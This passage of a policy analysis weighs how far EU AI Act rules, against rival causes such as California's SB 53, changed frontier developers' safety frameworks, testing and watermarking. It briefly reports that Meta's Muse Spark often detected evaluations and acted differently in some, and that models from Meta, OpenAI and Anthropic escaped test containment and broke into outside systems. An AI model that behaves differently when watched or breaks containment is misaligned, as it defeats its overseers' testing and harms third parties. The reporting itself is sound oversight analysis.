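Meta's framework contains an unusual number of figures. A model counts as "moderate or lower" for the main cyber risks if it solves fewer than 75% of the simple hacking exercises in every category, given ten tries at each task. For biological weapons, Meta's example standard requires a model to refuse or safely answer at least 80% of the questions in one test, and at least 40% when testers attack its safeguards. Reviewers for the index complained that Meta had not disclosed its thresholds. That seems too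 harsh, although Meta calls some of the figures illustrative and says it may revise them.

### Meta's reports on its 2026 models

Meta applied the framework to its new model in the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026. It concluded that Muse Spark probably posed a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards. After adding refusals, monitoring and ways to detect persistent misuse, Meta rated the remaining risk as moderate or lower. The report runs to more than 150 pages, comparable in length to some of Anthropic's system cards.

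Meta also published unfavourable results about Muse Spark. Apollo Research found that the model often recognised when it was being tested, and that its rate of this "evaluation awareness" was the highest Apollo had yet seen. Meta's follow-up found that this awareness had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities.

One test result shows why it is hard to judge a company by its own standard. Meta's Muse Spark scored 47.7% on a test of misaligned behaviour by AI agents, where a lower score is better. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 51.4%. The example limit in Meta's framework is 50%, so Muse Spark narrowly passed, while Gemini, a signatory's model, would have failed. Meta published that limit three weeks before the report, and outsiders can't tell whether it chose the figure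 before it knew the score.

Meta has since issued the *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report*, on a version that coordinates several agents, and the *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report*, on the next model. Less than a year earlier, it had not brought a system card into line with its own framework. Meta's reporting has visibly improved more than xAI's or Mistral's, even though Meta did not sign. Meta said the new framework and reports were meant to help its protections keep up with more capable models.

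Better reports did not prevent a serious failure. On 5 August 2026 Meta disclosed that Muse Spark 1.1 had reached the public internet during a hacking exercise and broken into another organisation's systems. US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Mark Zuckerberg questioning Meta's containment, monitoring and rules for testing models with reduced safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed similar failures in July. The public record gives no reason to think that signatories did better at keeping models contained during tests.

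### What the Chinese developers published

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had still not published a safety framework in June 2026. Of the three, only Z.ai had promised one, under the Seoul commitments.

Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek differ in how much they disclose. Z.ai answered the Future of Life Institute's survey and reported 20 to 30 technical staff working full-time on safety. Its written policy is to notify a regulator promptly if a model exceeds its threshold for unacceptable risk in testing. In November 2025 OpenAI had no written requirement to notify any outside body in that situation, although signing the Code obliges it to report to the AI Office in other ways. Reviewers praised Alibaba for being more open than its Chinese peers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and for dividing safety work between its model and security teams. They reported no progress at DeepSeek.

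These grades may understate what the companies do. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) cautioned that it rewards self-governance and public disclosure, which are less common in Chinese corporate culture. China also regulates advanced AI directly, so a company there has less need to write its own policy. But by 2026, reviewers called it "complete passivity" to leave the most extreme risks entirely to government guidance. The main finding on EU influence is that ten months of legal duties had not led any of the three to publish a framework. The AI Act doesn't require them to publish one, so they could have changed their testing without outsiders noticing.

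### Why the leaders were ahead before they signed

Signing the Code meant little extra work for companies that already tested their models thoroughly, and more for those with weak safety processes. If that difference determined who signed, signatories would show better safety practices than non-signatories even if the Code had changed nothing.

Scores from before the duties began fit this explanation. SaferAI rated companies on 65 criteria in July 2025, and Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported the results about two weeks before the start date. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. In SaferAI's later study, none of the five had moved by more than two points. The leaders were therefore already ahead, and their lead did not widen much in the months around the Code's arrival.

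The burden of complying can't explain every decision, though. Cohere signed even though its framework scored lowest of the twelve, and Mistral signed without having published one. A developer with no systemic-risk model takes on few obligations by signing. Signing would have been harder for Meta than its scores suggest, because it has released many models for anyone to download, and the Code's rules on monitoring use after release are hard to follow for such models. That may have weighed on its decision, though it isn't the reason Kaplan gave.

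The non-signatories also make a poor control group, because Meta and the Chinese developers have the same duties as signatories under the AI Act for any model they sell in the EU. Comparing the groups can therefore show, at most, what signing adds to the law's effect. It would miss any improvement the law caused in both groups, and Meta's use of language so close to the Code's suggests that there was some.

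The comparison is more useful for showing whether companies that started behind have improved since the deadline. Meta has, mostly in the spring of 2026. xAI published a framework within weeks of the duties taking effect but then made little visible progress. Mistral and the three Chinese developers had published nothing comparable by June 2026. Two of these six companies had signed at least the safety chapter, but Meta, which improved most, had not.

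Nationality predicts which developers have published safety frameworks better than signing does. Of the nine companies in the 2026 index, the five with published frameworks all have American owners, and the four without are French or Chinese. California's publication requirement could explain why the American companies revised their frameworks in public, but not why they had frameworks in the first place, because all five had published at least a draft before California passed the law.

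## How much of the change can be credited to the EU rules?

Any change in developers' safety practice after the EU rules might have happened without them, so measuring the rules' effect requires comparing what developers did with what they would have done otherwise. Nobody can observe what they would have done, so every estimate relies on a substitute, such as the same company a year earlier or a similar company outside the rules, and the obvious substitutes are all poor in this case.

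The answer also depends on whether the comparison is to a world without the Code or one without the whole AI Act. Without the Code, developers would still have had to assess risks and report serious incidents under the Act, but with much less guidance. If the Act had not existed either, they would have had only American state laws and their own promises.

### Why the counterfactual is hard to estimate

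There are very few developers to study. In a statement printed with the European Commission's safety chapter, its chairs wrote that they had drafted it for only about 5 to 15 companies. There is also no comparison group unaffected by the rules, because the Act binds non-signatories too.

Companies usually write one safety framework and release the same model in every market, so researchers can't compare a version of Claude or ChatGPT made under EU rules with one made outside them. If the rules changed how a company tests its models everywhere, a comparison between American and European users would show no effect.

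Developers could also prepare before the deadlines, so a comparison that starts in August 2025 can miss part of the effect. The same problem applies to measuring the effect of California's SB 53, which a senator introduced in January 2025, almost nine months before it became law.

Several developers also helped to write the rules. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) describes the company as a contributor to the Code. A developer has an interest in arguing for rules it already meets, and if it succeeds, it will comply without the rule having changed its conduct.

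Even the Californian law is not fully independent of the European one. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, points out that many of the same people worked on both. Yoshua Bengio publicly supported an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, and began chairing a working group on the Code soon after the governor vetoed the bill. Rishi Bommasani was a vice-chair for the Code's transparency chapter and co-wrote the report on AI policy that the governor commissioned after the veto. CSIS concludes that the rules developed together and that the EU did not simply export its model. If so, SB 53 might have looked different without the Code, and some of the change that California's law caused might be indirectly due to the EU rules.

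### The rival causes and their dates

The table lists events other than the EU deadlines of August 2025 and August 2026 that could explain changes in the same period.

| Date | Event | Changes it could explain |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to February 2025 | First voluntary safety policies, the Seoul commitments and their Paris deadline | Capability thresholds, system cards, some outside testing |
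| 29 September 2025 | California enacts SB 53, in force from 1 January 2026 | Public compliance frameworks, work on loss of control |
| December 2025 | New York's governor signs the RAISE Act, in force from 1 January 2027 | More detailed frameworks, faster incident reporting |
| April 2026 | Anthropic restricts access to its Mythos model, which can find software flaws on a large scale | Cyber tests, stronger filters, staged access |
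| July 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that their models broke into outside organisations | Containment, monitoring, incident handling |

Of the other laws that could explain the change, California's SB 53 is the strongest candidate because it overlaps with much of the EU rules. But it also built on existing practice. The California Legislature wrote into the law that major developers had "already voluntarily established" safety frameworks, and that the remaining problem was inconsistent and insufficient reporting.

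New York's RAISE Act is, for now, a weaker alternative explanation for the changes. The governor signed its final text on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A company revising its framework that spring might have anticipated the act but did not yet have to comply with it.

The jump in cyber capability also led to pressure on companies from the US government. CSIS reports that Mythos led the White House to consider reviewing the most capable models before release, though the order it issued in June 2026 made participation voluntary. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation also agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. If a system card from late 2026 describes more outside testing than one from 2025, US policy may explain the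 increase as much as the EU rules do.

The incidents gave developers another reason to act. When Dario Amodei promised on 12 September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and publish their findings freely, he cited the Hugging Face breach. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, observes that Amodei never mentioned Europe, although EU law already required much of what he described. That is fair for testing and incident reporting, but neither the Act nor the Code requires evaluators to work inside the company, so his promise of inside access is hard to credit to the EU rules.

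Of the other possible causes, pressure from customers and investors is the hardest to put a date on. Businesses commonly ask their suppliers for proof of good security, and OpenAI lists two standard forms of proof in its compliance framework, an ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 audits. OpenAI would probably keep them without any AI law. Other pressure, such as an investor's private warning after a breach, could be important without appearing in any published document.

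### A comparison with invented numbers

A common method, called difference-in-differences, takes the change among companies that signed and subtracts the change among those that didn't. It can work well with hundreds of companies. The numbers below are invented to show what happens with ten.

| Group | Use the practice before | Use it after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six signatories | 3 of 6 (50%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | +33 percentage points |
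| Four non-signatories | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | +25 percentage points |

Subtracting the non-signatories' 25-point rise from the signatories' 33-point rise gives an apparent effect of 8 percentage points in favour of signing. If just one more non-signatory had adopted the practice, that group would have risen from 1 of 4 to 3 of 4, or 50 points, and the estimate would be minus 17 points, making signing look substantially harmful rather than slightly beneficial.

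The result also depends on whether one counts all developers or only those that lacked the practice at the start. Among those that lacked it, two of three signatories and one of three non-signatories adopted it, so the gap in the original example is 33 percentage points instead of 8. If one more of these non-signatories had adopted it, the gap would be zero.

The original pattern could easily have arisen by chance. If three of the six companies without the practice adopted it at random, at least two of those three would be signatories half the time.

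More data would not fix the method's other problems. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the Code, which is doubtful because companies with good safety practices had less to lose by signing. It also subtracts some of the law's effect. If the extra non-signatory adopted the practice because the AI Act required it, the law would have changed one more company's conduct, but the estimate would have fallen by 25 points. Meta may be a real example, since it refused to sign and later published a framework with passages very close to the Code.

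### What only the EU requires

With so few companies, it is more useful to compare requirements. If a company adopts a practice that only EU law requires, California's law can't be the reason, but if both laws require it, either could be. The table draws mainly on the text of SB 53, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and METR (2026), which compares the laws.

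| Requirement | EU AI Act and Code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute covered | Normally above 10^25 operations | Above 10^26 | Above 10^26 |
| Safety framework | Full version to the AI Office; public summary if necessary | Published | Published, in more detail |
| Harmful manipulation | Must be assessed | Not listed | Not listed |
| Loss of control | Must be assessed | Covered | Covered |
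| Forecast of when a model will exceed the highest risk tier reached so far | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Independent testing | The default for each systemic risk, with exceptions | Disclose how far outsiders were involved | Same as California |
| Report on each new model | Confidential, with a public summary if necessary | Public | Public |
| Protection of model weights | Must withstand specified kinds of attacker | Describe the company's practices and follow them | Same as California |
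| Risk from internal use | Part of the risk assessment | Summary to the state, normally every three months | Same as California |
| Incident reports | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Maximum fine | Usually 3% of global turnover | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

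The requirements on manipulation, forecasts and independent testing are therefore the best places to look for a distinctly European effect, but the results are mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both added manipulation to their lists of risks, as the Code requires, though OpenAI had no settled way to assess it. OpenAI's public framework contains no forecast of when its models will reach a higher tier, though the company may have given one to the AI Office in confidence. OpenAI also commits to less independent testing in the framework than the Code requires, and METR's published reports show no clear increase in testers' access that can be traced to the EU.

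The weak result on independent testing is notable because companies evidently cared about this duty. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 to address opponents' concerns. CSIS reports that New York removed a similar duty after fierce opposition. Companies seldom fight a rule that places no burden on them, so the Code's version probably asks for more than they would have done voluntarily. If the rules were strongly affecting tests, this duty should have produced a visible change, unless the change is in the confidential reports. METR notes that Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, but these will check whether a company followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe.

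The same method can identify California's influence, which extends beyond OpenAI's severity threshold to how it treats models used internally. OpenAI applies its framework to some of these models because of risks from "circumventing oversight mechanisms", a phrase from California's law. The Code also covers internal use, but OpenAI's lawyers apparently started from the Californian text here.

However, a borrowed phrase shows only that someone at the company read the law while drafting the document. The company's engineers may not have changed any tests, so this method is better at explaining the wording of companies' documents than their safety practice.

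Models trained with between 10^25 and 10^26 operations fall under the EU rules only, but they don't show what a company would do under EU law alone, because companies write one framework for all their advanced models. CSIS, using estimates from the research group Epoch AI, counted about fifteen such models in May 2026 and only three above the Californian threshold of 10^26. Anthropic published its compliance framework expressly for California's SB 53, even though none of the three models CSIS counted above that threshold was its own.

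### Dating changes and reading companies' reasons

A change that comes just before a deadline is more likely to be a response to it, especially if no other deadline is near. Google DeepMind added manipulation to the risks covered by its framework soon after the EU duties began and a week before California enacted SB 53. That timing suggests a response to the EU rules, though Google attributed the change to its own research. Anthropic's compliance framework is more likely to be a response to SB 53, because it came out just before that law took effect.

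OpenAI's framework of May 2026 is harder to attribute. California's requirement to publish one had been in force for almost five months by then, so the timing makes the EU rules a slightly more likely cause. But Mythos and the final New York law could also have influenced OpenAI that spring. Almost every month in this period had some event that could explain a new safety document.

Companies' own explanations help, but they depend on the audience. OpenAI published *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* on 31 July 2026, two days before enforcement began. The post said that OpenAI had strengthened its safety, security and transparency "in line with the EU framework", and that it had tested models extensively and published system cards for years. A company facing a new regulator has reason to say both, since the first makes it look cooperative and the second makes it look as if it had always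 been responsible. Neither statement identifies a test that OpenAI would not have run without the rules.

Anthropic also spoke in general terms when it said its compliance framework came from its own earlier practices. This is useful evidence that neither the EU rules nor SB 53 had a large effect on its testing, because the company was praising SB 53 and could have given it more credit.

An explanation of why a company changed its practice is more convincing when it names a specific change, a specific law and a reason the company would have preferred not to act. Statements about safety testing rarely do all this, but one recent statement about a different EU duty does.

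### Why output marking is easier to attribute

Article 50, a separate part of the AI Act, took effect on 2 August 2026, the day the Commission's enforcement powers began. It requires companies to mark AI-generated content so that machines can recognise it. It is a transparency rule with its own code of practice. Ten days later, Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*, reported that Anthropic had signed that code and would mark content for all users, not only Europeans.

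Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes how word choice can carry a watermark. A language model writes one word at a time and often has several equally good choices, such as "overcast" or "grey". The choice is normally random, but a watermark makes it depend on a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers can't see any difference, but someone with the key can check whether a long passage follows the expected pattern. The method works poorly on short texts and on passages where only one word is correct.

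Anthropic wrote that it was watermarking Claude's output "to comply with the EU AI Act". It applied the watermark worldwide because it did not yet have a durable way to limit it by region. The August announcement covered future models, so the headline overstated how much of Claude's output Anthropic was already marking. The company has since extended the marks to many older models, including Claude Opus 4.5, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

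The EU is the obvious cause of Anthropic's decision to watermark Claude's text. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires text watermarks. Improvements in model capability don't explain the timing either, because the method already existed. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist, proposed the basic approach in 2022, and Google DeepMind published the version Anthropic uses in 2024, so Anthropic could have adopted it two years earlier. Anthropic also had little commercial reason to add the watermark, and spent much of its announcement assuring customers that it would not make Claude worse, slower or more expensive.

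Safety testing has almost none of these advantages. Developers tested for dangerous capabilities before the Code, two laws now cover most of the same risks, and developers have good reason to test a more dangerous model harder under any law. Outsiders also can't read Anthropic's Model Report, though they can find out whether Claude's text carries a watermark.

Even this clear case supports a conclusion about only one company. The trade publication Search Engine Journal reported that Google's watermark covers text from the Gemini app, while OpenAI did not yet list text among the formats it marks. Google had already tried the method on live Gemini traffic for its 2024 paper, so the EU duty can't be the origin of its work. An average effect across the three companies would be misleading, because the rule prompted a new practice at Anthropic, applied to an existing one at Google, and had not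 yet led to text marking at OpenAI.

The case also shows that EU law can change what an American company does for customers everywhere. Claude's text carries the same watermark in Paris and New York, so someone comparing the two might wrongly conclude that the EU rule had no effect.

### Where the observed changes belong

The table applies these methods to the main changes at the large developers. "Shared" means the EU rules and at least one other cause could each explain the change.

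| Change | Most likely source | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic list harmful manipulation | Probably EU-driven | California doesn't require it, and both had left it out of their own policies |
| OpenAI's Irish board oversees systemic risk | Probably EU-driven | OpenAI created the role for EU purposes |
| OpenAI reviews Model Reports every six months and plans remedies for breaches of the Code | Probably EU-driven | Both commitments follow the Code and apply only to EU duties |
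| Google recommends protection against insiders and well-funded criminals | Probably EU-driven, with less confidence | It closely matches the Code, but appeared in the same month as Mythos |
| OpenAI notifies the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach | Probably EU-driven | Californian officials said the breach fell below their threshold |
| Anthropic and OpenAI publish separate compliance frameworks | Shared | Both documents serve SB 53 and the EU rules |
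| New tiers and tests for loss of control | Shared | Both laws cover it, and models were becoming more autonomous |
| Anthropic publishes regular Risk Reports | Shared | They overlap with legal reports but grew out of its own policy |
| Meta names a responsible director and reports on each frontier model | Shared | The wording resembles the Code, but Meta also faced SB 53 and had a more capable model |
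| Google tests manipulation on thousands of people | Already under way | Its research came first, though the Code may have affected the timing |
| Broader alignment tests and outside evaluation | Already under way | Anthropic and OpenAI had both before August 2025 |
| Stronger cyber filters | Mostly growing capability | Anthropic and OpenAI tied them to what their models could do |
| OpenAI halts development for two weeks and reports misalignment faster | Mostly the incidents | OpenAI presented both as responses to specific failures |

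The changes easiest to credit to the EU rules mostly concern what companies list, who is responsible, and what they tell the regulator. Changes to tests and filters, which affect users' safety more directly, mostly have other explanations. This pattern is partly due to the method, because a new board role is easy to trace to a legal clause, while a better biological test has many possible causes. But the evidence on independent testing suggests the pattern is also partly real.

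### Whether the law prevented backsliding

A sceptic can make a strong case from this table that the rules mainly led companies to relabel work they were already doing. The leading companies already did most of what the Code requires. Their tests improved as their models became more dangerous, as one would expect even without a law. Some of the distinctly European changes, such as OpenAI's entry on manipulation, are little more than words, and Meta improved a great deal without signing the Code.

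Defenders of the rules can answer that the public record leaves out the documents where an effect would be largest. They can also point to the fines, which for a company with $10 billion in turnover could reach $300 million in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation in California. However, the Commission could not impose fines before August 2026, so the threat of them better explains how companies prepared during the first year than how they acted.

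Their best argument is that existing practices might have weakened without the rules. Suppose a company spent 20 days testing each model in 2025 and still spends 20 days in 2026. A before-and-after comparison shows no change. But if competition would otherwise have pushed the company down to 10 days, the rules have preserved half of its testing. Sceptics assume that practice would have stayed the same or improved without the law.

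That assumption is doubtful, because developers were loosening some promises before the EU duties began, and four of them later weakened their promises to pause. The commitments that companies loosened in 2026 mostly went beyond the law, such as Anthropic's promise to protect its models against state-backed attackers. Subjects the law covers generally stayed in at least one binding document, even when a company removed them from its voluntary policy, as Anthropic did with its work on cyber offence.

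This pattern would appear if the law were keeping companies from dropping below a minimum, but also if companies gave up their most expensive promises first, since those tend to exceed legal requirements. It therefore makes the backsliding argument plausible but does not confirm it.

The American and European laws also protect against different ways of weakening safety commitments. Under SB 53, a large developer must follow the framework it publishes, but it can publish a weaker one if it explains the change within 30 days. The New York State Senate's text has the same rule. This makes it hard for a company to drop a promise quietly, which was the advantage Anthropic saw in SB 53. The Code goes further by requiring a signatory's framework to remain state-of-the-art and cover all four specified risks, which limits how far the company can openly lower its standards. If the laws do prevent companies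 from weakening their commitments, the EU's specific contribution should be to stop them from doing so even when they are willing to announce it.

No known case yet shows the AI Office doing this. Good evidence would be a developer announcing a weaker safeguard, citing its competitors, and then restoring the safeguard after the AI Office objects. But the dispute might take place entirely in confidential letters, in which case the public would see only an unchanged framework.
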